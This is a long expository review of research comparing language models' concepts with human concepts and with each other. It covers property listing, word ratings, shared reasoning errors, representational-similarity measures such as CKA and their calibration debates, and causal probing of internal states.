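A model might fail to mention feelings because it doesn't connect the word with them, or because it mentions other things first. To distinguish these explanations, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated with models an experiment in which people had rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time. The models scored each noun from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion".

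Here the models were much closer to people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.72. The main text gives a human ceiling of about 0.89, roughly 0.13 above Claude's score. An appendix gives an average ceiling of 0.78, with values from 0.62 to 0.91 for single dimensions, and the best models nearly reach that average. Larger models also did better, unlike in property generation. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 rose from 0.30 with 4 billion weights to 0.71 with 27 billion.

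The exception was the dimension for self-motion, which had a correlation of only 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6. Larger models were not reliably better. Since this is a single dimension, some models may simply have interpreted the statement differently from people.

The researchers also looked inside two small models, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, using sparse autoencoders. They collected features that became active when the model was about to produce certain kinds of noun, such as words for emotions. They then prompted the model to list properties of each of the 751 rated nouns and measured the features just before it answered. For most dimensions, the activity of the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations this high over 751 nouns are very unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search through many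 features.

Forcing a feature to be highly active changed the answers in the expected direction. The social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and the internal-state feature raised the share of internal-state answers by 9.4 points. However, the features only partly matched their concepts. One that tracked the social ratings responded mainly to words for family and kinship, and one for self-motion responded to forceful or momentous events.

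These results suggest that the models mostly have the information but don't bring it up the way people do. The evidence from internal states is especially useful because the features were active just as the model was about to list properties. But it comes from two small models and can't be assumed to hold for Claude or GPT. The ratings are limited for a different reason. The human ratings were published in 2017, and a model could have learned from text how people rate words without using that knowledge for anything else.

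The first things that come to mind are only part of a concept. A lawyer and a recently divorced parent might list very different things for "custody" and still agree in every case on what counts as custody. The difference could still matter in practice, since people often ask models open questions. A model might answer, if asked, that retired people get lonely, but write only about pensions when helping someone plan their retirement.

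A simple test would be to ask the models for properties from a day in someone's life, or to ask them to imagine being a participant in the original experiment. If they then answered as people do, the gap would be a default way of answering, like the models' preference for comparing time to a river. If the gap remained, it would more likely reflect how the concepts themselves are organised. Theories on which meaning requires grounding predict that some of the gap would remain.

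### How much of the gap comes from the design

In the first experiment, German speakers read German words, while the models read English translations. A German who hears "Heimat" may think of a village and a dialect, but "homeland" might remind an English speaker of border security. Translation probably lowers the correlation between models and people, but not the correlation between two models that both read English. But Kelly and colleagues ran the second experiment in English, and the gap there was about as large.

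The second experiment has a different problem. Participants were instructed to choose clues that separate a word from similar words, not to list whatever came to mind when they read it. A model might therefore give fewer feelings because it selects clues by a different standard. The result is better evidence of a difference in how models and people describe abstract concepts than of a difference in what occurs to them.

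The human ceilings also make the gap look larger than it would between one model and one person. Each compares the average of a whole group with the average of another group, and averages agree far more than individuals do. The standard formula for this is

R = Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two single people and R is the correlation between two groups of N people. In the second experiment, about 30 people answered each word and R was 0.91, so r is only about 0.25. By the same reasoning, one person's answers would correlate with the group average at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. The best model reached 0.36.

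But 0.48 is too low a standard for the models, because it is based on a person who answers once. The researchers averaged each model's answers over ten runs, which removes much of the randomness. If a person could do the task ten times with a fresh mind, their average would also be closer to the group's. How much closer depends on whether people's answers differ because of lasting differences in outlook or because of what occurs to them that day. The fair standard for a single model is between 0.48 and 0.91. All 21 models fall below that range, though perhaps by much less than the published ceiling suggests.

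More runs would not have raised the models' correlation with people much. When Chlapanis and colleagues ran the smallest Gemma model 100 times instead of ten on the first experiment, its correlation rose by only 0.013.

Using a language model to sort the answers into categories could also have distorted the results. In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with a human expert on 67 percent of the answers, while two human coders in the original study agreed on 77 percent. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels 69 percent of the time, slightly more than two people had agreed with each other. The researchers also had answers from the three frontier models coded by hand, and the average correlation with people changed by only 0.014, so the automated coding doesn't explain why the models differ from people. It could still make the models look more alike than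 they are, because any bias in the coder affects all their answers in the same way.

The 119 concrete words in the second experiment are a useful control. The three frontier models in the table averaged 0.49 on concrete words and 0.23 on abstract ones, with a human ceiling just above 0.9 for both. The gap between models and the ceiling was therefore well over half as large for concrete words as for abstract ones. Chlapanis and colleagues take the higher scores on concrete words as a sign that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but this is only partly right. These models are unlikely to have a strange understanding of ordinary objects, so much of the gap probably comes from the experiment's design or from a general difference in how models answer.

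The remaining drop, from 0.49 to 0.23, is harder to explain away because the instructions and the coder were the same for concrete and abstract words. On concrete words, models were about as close to people as to each other, so the coder alone didn't make the models look alike. Abstract answers may be harder to sort, which would increase the effect of the coder's bias. Unless that explains the drop, it is the study's best evidence for a shared difference, though it is considerably smaller than the headline figures.

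### Objects, categories and the senses

The evidence for similarity between models and people is strongest for concrete things. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu, Wen and their co-workers (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements from models about sets of three, drawn from 1,854 natural objects. For each set, the model picked the odd one out. Given a dog, a sheep and a leash, it could pair the dog with the sheep because both are animals, or with the leash because people use them together, so the choice shows which similarity counts for more. There are about a billion possible sets, so the researchers used the judgements to fit 66 numbers for each object that together account for the choices.

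People can interpret the 66 dimensions, which also matched patterns of brain activity in regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' object concepts share basic features with people's but are not identical to them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for models trained on text. In that study, models inferred concepts from context, and the resulting representations predicted people's judgements.

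Models and people can agree about which things belong together and still differ within a category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item was of its category, and they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers used a program to group more than 40 models' internal states for these words. The groups matched the human categories at about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

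The models matched people less closely on typicality. If a model's internal states reflect typicality, its states for "robin" and "bird" should be closer together than those for "penguin" and "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The highest correlation was 0.38, for BERT, a small model from 2018 built for analysing text.

This is limited evidence about models' concepts. The main comparison used the list of numbers that represents each word before any of the model's layers have processed it. A model might represent typicality in another form, or only when a question calls for it. It could therefore represent penguins as unusual birds without placing "penguin" further from "bird" than more typical birds. States from later layers did even worse, but the researchers had picked those layers for how well they separated the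 categories. Shani and colleagues also could not include closed frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

They also conclude that models compress information more efficiently while people keep more nuance. Their measure is the sum of the number of bits needed to say which group an item is in and the spread of the models' internal states within each group. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. But the program that made the models' groups looks for groupings with little spread, which favours them on this measure because people didn't form their categories to minimise that spread.

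One would expect a system that learned from text to differ from people most on the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were most like people's on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, less similar on sensory dimensions, and least similar on movement dimensions, such as how much a word involves the hands or feet. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual dimensions. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 to its training on images, although the two models differ in many other ways.

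These models are now old. PolyU, the Hong Kong university where the project was based, lists them as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. In Chlapanis and colleagues' newer ratings, the large closed models correlated with people at 0.80 to 0.89 on sensory dimensions. That difference seems to have shrunk a lot, though the words and questions were not the same. The models were still weakest on movement. Some of this weakness may be easy to fix, since *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their other ratings.

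Two learners can also acquire the same concept in different ways. People learn a lot from language alone, as Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's results. Most people who understand what a glacier is, for example, have never touched one.

### The same mistakes in everyday reasoning

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared people and models on 433 questions that, unlike ratings and odd-one-out choices, have right and wrong answers. Each question describes an everyday event and leaves a gap to fill with one of two options. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. In another, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the right answer is that the painting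 is still to the north.

The researchers tested 142 people, each on 55 of the questions, and 46 models, 42 of them open-weight. People were right only 71 percent of the time, and they struggled with the same kinds of question as the models. Each of the 11 types of question had two versions, one asking for the outcome and one for the cause. Across these 22 sets, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, the model most like them, favoured the right answer.

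People and models were also similar on individual questions. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Within the same type of question, people tended to make more mistakes where the models were less sure of the right answer, even after the researchers adjusted for how common the word sequences were. When the researchers changed only the object, 79 percent of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent said the same of stew. The size of such effects in Gemma 4 12B had a correlation of 0.40 with their size in people.

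When people in a second group later returned to questions they had got wrong, they tended to make the same mistakes, and some defended them in writing, so the mistakes were not just carelessness. Some may even be reasonable. Stories usually mention a stove because it matters, so a reader might assume that the stew ends up on it. Models could have learned the same expectation from stories. That would be a real similarity between models and people, but in how they read stories rather than in how they think about heat.

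Studdiford and Lupyan also tested whether the average of the human answers predicted a given person's answers better than Gemma 4 12B did. In 15 of the 22 sets, it was not significantly better. Each set has only about 20 questions, so a moderate advantage for the human average could easily have gone unnoticed. Even so, the model matched people much more closely here than in the property-generation experiments.

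To find out what makes the models answer like people, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the object changed, such as from a painting to a mountain, and others mainly when the relation changed, such as from north to south. Switching off the first kind made Gemma 4 12B's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. The human-like pattern of answers therefore depends on the model's sensitivity to particular objects. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also reason largely by matching patterns. That is a plausible explanation of the shared mistakes, but the same experiment can't be done on people.

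### Where the likeness ends

The models that resembled people most in this study were not the best ones. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 percent, and both were less like people because they avoided many human mistakes. In property generation, too, the three frontier models were further from people than some small open-weight models. On the ratings, however, the stronger models were closer to people. This is probably because people agree on the ratings, so a more capable model gives the human answer, whereas on the questions about soup and paintings it gives the correct answer, which people often miss.

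Avoiding human mistakes doesn't by itself mean a model has acquired a non-human concept. Someone who learns that the painting stays to the north has a better grasp of the ordinary concept of north. The relevant evidence is the mistakes that models still make. At those accuracies, DeepSeek-R1 missed about 43 of the 433 questions and GPT-5.2 about 56. If their errors were independent, they would have about six in common, or somewhat more if some questions are hard for everyone. A much larger overlap, on questions that nearly all the people got right, would show the shared, non-human errors that the property-generation results can only suggest.

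## Comparing the internal representations of different models

Two models that make the same mistakes may still work differently inside, so the next check compares their internal states. Researchers can't compare these number by number, because one model may use 4,096 numbers to represent each token and another 2,048. Even when both use the same amount, the 17th number in one model has no particular connection with the 17th in the other, because each model starts from its own random weights.

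Researchers therefore compare how each model arranges the same inputs. They might give two models the same 1,000 sentences and measure, within each model, how similar the internal states are for every pair of sentences. This produces a 1,000-by-1,000 table for each model, so the tables can be compared even if the models' internal states are lists of different lengths. Similarly, someone could check whether two maps show the same country by comparing the relative distances between towns, even if the maps differ in scale and one is upside down.

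Papers in this field call any such list of numbers a representation, whether or not the model uses it to produce its output. The scores below therefore measure how similar the models' internal states are, but don't show that the models share representations in the stricter sense. All the scores come from models with published weights, none of which is close to the 2026 frontier.

### Two ways to score similarity

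Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables as wholes. Each entry in a table is the inner product of two internal states: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The next step is to centre each table, by subtracting the average of the row and the average of the column from every entry and adding back the average of the whole table. If K and L are the two centred tables, and Kᵢⱼ is the entry for inputs i and j, then

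CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The top of the fraction is large if the inputs that are unusually similar in one model are also unusually similar in the other. The bottom keeps the score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from their overall size and orientation.

Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only the inputs that each model places closest together. For each input, researchers find the k inputs closest to it in each model and calculate the share that the two models have in common. They average this share over all the inputs. Suppose k is 2 and the inputs are the words "tide", "moon", "wave", "cousin", "aunt" and "uncle". If the two words closest to "tide" are "moon" and "wave" in one model and "wave" and "aunt" in the other, the overlap for "tide" is 0.5.

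If the models also share one neighbour out of two for every other word, their score is 0.5, slightly above the 0.4 expected by chance. Each word has five possible neighbours, so two models that each chose two at random would share 2/5 of them on average. For k neighbours and n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, as in most of the studies below, it is just under 0.01.

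The two scores can disagree. Suppose two models both put 500 animals far away from 500 vehicles, but each model arranges the items within each group at random. CKA will be close to 1, because the gap between the groups dominates both tables, but the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours will be only about 0.02. Neighbour overlap can also be higher than CKA. If six words lie along a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 in one model and at 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101 in another, every word has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap for one neighbour is 1, but CKA is only 0.82.

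### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes. A photograph of a beach and a sentence about a beach both come from the same world. A model trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should therefore develop similar internal representations, because both learn the structure of the world that produced their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to the training data.

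In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected the first layers of one image model to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between, and the combined model still performed well. Huh and colleagues later compared 78 image models using nearest-neighbour overlap. They found that models that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weaker models did.

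They also compared image models with language models. They gave the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked whether each picture and its caption had the same neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the image models. Language models that matched the image model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

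Agreement between a language model and an image model is more interesting than agreement between two language models, which may have been trained on the same websites. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and describe the same things, so both models might be learning how people portray the world.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes for the convergence. Fewer internal representations suit a model that has to do many tasks than one that does only a few. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger models, which narrows the possibilities further.

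Whether a shared arrangement would be a human one depends on what causes it. People also have to do many things in the same world, so the pressure from tasks should push brains and models in the same direction. Huh and colleagues cite known similarities between networks and brains in support of their hypothesis. The preference for simple solutions, however, comes from how networks learn. If that preference is the main cause, all models could end up with an arrangement that no person has. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the models are converging to. It adds that their size and design are unlikely to explain the similarity fully, because the similarity also depends on which inputs researchers choose.

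### Whether larger models only appear more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is width, the length of the list of numbers a model produces for each input. If two models give every input a long list of random numbers, each input is far more similar to itself than to any other input. Both models' similarity tables then have much higher values on the diagonal than elsewhere, so CKA is high.

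For lists of random numbers, CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the length of the lists and n is the number of inputs. Among the models that Gröger and colleagues compared, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, which gives chance levels from 0.16 to 0.89 for random lists. Real internal states vary in fewer directions than random numbers do, so their chance level is lower, but it can still rise as models get wider. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours compared for each input.

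The other reason is that deeper models allow more comparisons between layers. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304. The more comparisons there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance.

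Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture went with a random one. They recalculated the highest score over all the layers, repeated this many times, and set a threshold t that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

(observed score − t) / (1 − t)

or 0 if the observed score is below t. The formula has the same form as chance-corrected agreement, but it subtracts a score near the top of what chance produces instead of the average.

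They applied this method to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, released in 2022 and 2023. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A further test suggested that better models agree more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

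Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on an overall arrangement. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with identical overall arrangements would also have identical neighbourhoods. Their result concerns a trend, and a flat trend would only mean that better models are no more alike than weaker ones. The models could still have some overall similarity.

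### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The trend in CKA might have weakened because models differ in these distances rather than in their overall arrangement.

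To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a score that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Building one starts with the shortest link between any two inputs and repeatedly adds the next shortest, skipping links between inputs that are already connected. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

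You and colleagues applied this tree score to 204 pairs of models from the same families, again with 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and the same calibration. Every pair scored above chance, and more capable models generally had more links in common. Across the pairs, the tree score and nearest-neighbour overlap correlated at 0.968. They concluded that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and across the whole arrangement.

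They then reduced the weight of a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two models. A link that is 10 percent longer in one model keeps 91 percent of its weight under the mildest penalty, 39 percent under one ten times as strict, and almost nothing under one a hundred times as strict. The models' average scores fell to about 84, 37 and 6 percent of their original values, respectively. Scores have to fall as the penalty becomes stricter, but the advantage of more capable models also shrank, in both local and global scores. The models seem to agree much better on which things are related than on how closely those things are related.

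### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, questioned both results in October. They criticised the tree score because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their measurements, these links made up about 85 percent of each tree and about 88 percent of the links that two models shared. The tree score is therefore largely nearest-neighbour overlap with k set to 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. Only the remaining links, which connect separate clusters, could show a common overall arrangement. These matched more often than expected by chance in at least 93 percent of the pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match improves with model size.

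They criticize the calibration because the chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer and is highest in layers whose internal states vary in many directions. When researchers shuffle the captions and take the highest score, that score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the two models really match.

Suppose a small language model's best match with an image model is 0.40 and a large one's is 0.50, but the threshold is 0.20 for the small model and 0.40 for the large one. Calibration turns these matches into scores of 0.25 and 0.17, so the large model now appears less similar to the image model than the small one does. This correction is fair if the higher threshold comes from the layers that produced the large model's best match, but not if it comes from other layers.

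Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with image models.

| Language models | Billions of weights | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

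The trend persisted in Pythia, where the original score rose faster than the threshold. In the other families, the threshold rose at least as fast as the score. When the researchers compared the middle or last layers instead of searching for the best match, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their own evidence has weaknesses too. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models would fall into order of size by chance one time in six. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to hold when they calibrated each pair of layers before picking the highest score, but it reversed to −0.88. Calibrating after the search can't be the whole explanation for the LLaMA-1 family.

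Even the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap, which had held up under every other correction, can depend on a technical choice, and this matters for everyone in the dispute. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values in the internal states before comparing them. With clipping, larger BLOOMZ models were more similar to image models, and the correlations between size and similarity at the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Without clipping, larger models were less similar, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92.

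### How fine the agreement is

The scores are also low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), another critique of the hypothesis, found that nearest-neighbour overlap between image and language models falls sharply when researchers use many more pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to what counts as a neighbour. Among 256 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a beach may include any other beach, but among 16,384 there may be hundreds of beaches, and the two models have to agree on which ten are most like the first.

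When Shi and colleagues made this change, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance would give about 0.04 before the change and 0.0006 after it, so the overlap was still above chance, but the models now shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures. This suggests that image and language models agree much more on broad groups than on fine distinctions within them.

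The overlap fell at different rates for different pairs of models. Each doubling of the number of pictures reduced it by about a third for an image model and a language model, and by about 14 percent for two image models. It hardly changed for two Pythia language models with 410 million weights each, which had the same design and training text and differed only in their random starting point. This last pair is the most relevant to shared concepts, because both are language models and their representations match even on fine distinctions. The result shows that one way of training can reliably produce the same detailed arrangement, but leaves open whether rival companies' models have it too.

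If frontier models share an understanding that differs from human understanding, the fine distinctions that language models share with each other but not with image models would be a natural place to look for non-human concepts. Many of these distinctions would probably be human too, since people use language to make distinctions that no photograph shows, such as the one between a loan and a gift.

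### Whether people share the arrangement

Several studies have found that the features neural networks share with each other are also the ones they share with brains. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) selected some sentences and images that different networks represent similarly and others that they represent differently. According to Hosseini's summary, the networks' internal states corresponded better to brain activity when the networks' representations were more similar to each other. The researchers also tested the reverse for images, and found that the networks represented images more similarly when different people's brains responded alike to them. They conclude that good networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations.

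In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) split the internal states of many image models into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and measured how far each dimension also appeared in other models. They then compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The dimensions that most resembled brain activity were those shared by many models. Reducing each model to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

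Two other papers report similar results. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 image models with recordings from a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects. The more widely a model's dimensions were shared with other models, the better it predicted the recordings (a correlation of 0.74). *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* describes 30 small networks that learned concepts separately. Fourteen arranged the concepts in much the same way, and those 14 matched a model of human word meaning better than the other 16 did.

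If this pattern holds for language models, it counts against the idea that they share a non-human understanding. The features they share would mostly be human too, and their non-human features would mostly be specific to single models. But nearly all of the evidence is about vision. Only Hosseini and colleagues test language models, and those models are at least two years old. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) suggests a further test. If models and brains are approaching the same arrangement, whatever makes models more alike, such as greater size or ability, should also make them more like brains.

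A less interesting possible explanation for the results is that some sentences and images are simply clear, so networks and brains all represent them similarly, while unclear ones produce noise in both. In Hosseini's summary, the sets of images also differed in how cluttered and attractive they were. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) adds that researchers still lack a stable way to measure how much a large group of models agrees on a single input. Chen and Bonner compared different dimensions on the same photographs, so differences between images are less likely to explain their finding.

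Even if the dimensions that networks share tend to be more human, some may have no human counterpart. For example, ten dimensions could account for most of a network's similarity to the brain, and the network could still have an eleventh that every other network shares but no person does. Brain scans might miss a human counterpart to that dimension, because each point in a typical scan averages over a very large number of nerve cells. Failing to find a match in a scan is therefore weak evidence that a dimension is non-human, and researchers would also have to check whether people's judgements vary along it.

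Some researchers doubt that universality extends very far. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes its name from a biological term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. It accepts that brains and networks share some representations, but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict the strong version of the universality claim. Supporters and critics debated the question at CCN's *Community Event* (2025), a session at a neuroscience conference, where they also discussed whether a feature that networks do not share must also be unlike the brain. If not, a feature found in only one model could still be human-like.

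These findings are hard to reconcile with the property-generation results for abstract words, where three frontier models were closer to each other than to people. The two kinds of study may measure different things. A model could represent sentences about grief much as a brain does and still list different properties than people do when asked what grief brings to mind. The brain studies also rely heavily on photographs, which tend to show concrete things, and models and people were fairly close on those.

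### Similar arrangements with different contents

Even a perfect CKA score would not show what the models' internal states represent. Suppose one model has a state that varies with how closely two people are related, and another has a state that varies with how often two people are likely to meet. In most families, closer relatives meet more often, as siblings do compared with second cousins. If researchers test both models on ordinary families, the two models' states will be arranged in almost the same way and CKA will be close to 1. The arrangements would differ if the tests included a brother who emigrated 30 years ago, or a neighbour who comes to dinner every week.

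Landau and Keren raise Fodor's problem of the dog and the badly lit horse against the Platonic hypothesis, because the hypothesis's evidence shows only that states vary together. They accept that models may develop similar useful structures, but argue that this does not show that models are recovering the structure of reality itself. Similar arrangements also do not establish shared concepts. The brain studies have the same limitation, because they too measure whether states vary together.

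They cite the results of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the problem is practical as well as philosophical, since larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. This treats two different problems as one. Calibration can remove similarity that arises by chance, but no amount of shuffling would remove the similarity between kinship and frequent meetings, because the two are correlated in the families the researchers used.

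Like Beckmann and Queloz, Landau and Keren allow that learning can give a model's states content, even though language models lack the evolutionary history that some theories require. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who ties a state's content to how it helps a system succeed. On that view, asking whether two models' states match may make little sense unless we specify a task.

Better inputs could answer part of the question about the families. If the emigrated brother counts as close in one model and distant in the other, the models never had the same representation, however high the earlier score was. If he counts as close in both, that supports the view that both models represent kinship rather than how often people meet, though something else might still explain the match. To find out whether either model uses the state when it answers questions about relatives, researchers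 have to change the state and see whether the answers change.

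## Tracing shared errors and shared methods to internal mechanisms

Similarity scores can't show whether a model uses a state. Causal intervention can, by changing the state and checking whether the output changes.

### Ways of changing a state

Ablation removes part of a state, for example by setting it to zero. If the answers stay the same, the model probably didn't need that part. Patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model is adding 21 and 59, and researchers replace its state for "21" with its state for "36" from a different sum. If the answer changes from 80 to 95, the copied state carries the number that the model uses.

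Both methods can mislead. A big enough change will disrupt a model's answers no matter what it removes, so researchers need to compare it with a random change of the same size. Ablation can also make a state look less important than it is, because models often have several mechanisms for the same task, and another may take over.

To trace a shared error to a shared mechanism, researchers would have to find the internal state that causes the wrong answer in each model, then show that equivalent changes to those states correct the error in all of them.

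### Similarity on hard and easy problems

If models are internally similar because they have all reached the same correct understanding, they should be most similar on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems that covered school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. A problem counted as hard if at most four of the 14 smaller models solved it, and as easy if at least ten did.

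The models were more alike on the hard problems, where their average CKA, the score for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, was 0.897, compared with 0.830 on the easy ones. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed at it have to work alike, while science questions allow more ways to reach the answer. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test.

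They also compared early and late layers. In each model, they looked for the first layer at which a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 up to that point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that models process a question in similar ways but produce the answer in different ways.

Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict from one model's internal states whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the part of the state that the probe relied on. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, this changed about one of the 70 answers (1.5 percent). In a larger test on the easy problems, 5.5 percent of answers changed. Usama and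 Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

### How much of this holds up

The most useful result may be that untrained networks with random weights, tested as a control, had a higher average CKA (0.864) than the trained models (0.612). Models can therefore score highly without having learned anything. Wide models get high CKA scores by chance, but that isn't the whole explanation, because the untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). These networks probably place texts with the same words close together.

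Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity is left over from their common design and data. The numbers fit the first claim but don't establish the second, because two trained models could be less alike overall and still be alike in new ways that both learned.

The difference between hard and easy problems is less certain. CKA would be about 0.94 on 201 inputs if each model's states were just lists of 3,072 random numbers, the width of some of these models. Real states have a lower chance level, but without the kind of calibration that Gröger and colleagues used, it is hard to say how far the scores of 0.897 and 0.830 exceed chance. The result also depends on the subject. Hard problems scored higher by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These differences average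 only 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled, so some of the pooled difference may come from hard and easy problems covering a different mix of subjects.

There are also signs that the scoring missed correct answers. Larger models in a family normally do better, but the Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights were right 55.0, 56.4, 49.4 and 51.0 percent of the time. Only the 72-billion-weight model did clearly better, at 80.1 percent. If the software failed to recognise answers in an unexpected format, some problems counted as "hard" only because many models answered them in such a format.

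The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 probably happens close to the output, because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. A model's last layers convert its internal state into a prediction of the next token from its own vocabulary, so two models could differ a lot there even if they reached the answer in the same way.

The ablation result is the least informative about shared understanding, because the part that Usama and Chang removed tracks whether the model will be right rather than which answer it will give. Removing that part may not change the answers, just as removing a car's fuel gauge doesn't stop the car, even though the engine needs fuel. Removing a state that tracks the subject of the question would have been more informative. The paper also doesn't explain how a probe built for one model's list of numbers can read another model's list, which may have a different length.

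The paper does not separate cases where two models chose the same wrong answer from cases where they chose different wrong answers, which is the most important comparison for shared errors. It combines both into one CKA score of 0.959. Pairs of models had more similar internal states on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906), although the number of problems in each group also affects CKA. At the least, models can have very similar internal states and still give different answers.

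### Two studies of why models fail

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model that can do a task sometimes fails when the request is reworded. On one set of words, Llama 3.1 8B was up to four times as accurate at giving opposites with some prompts as with others.

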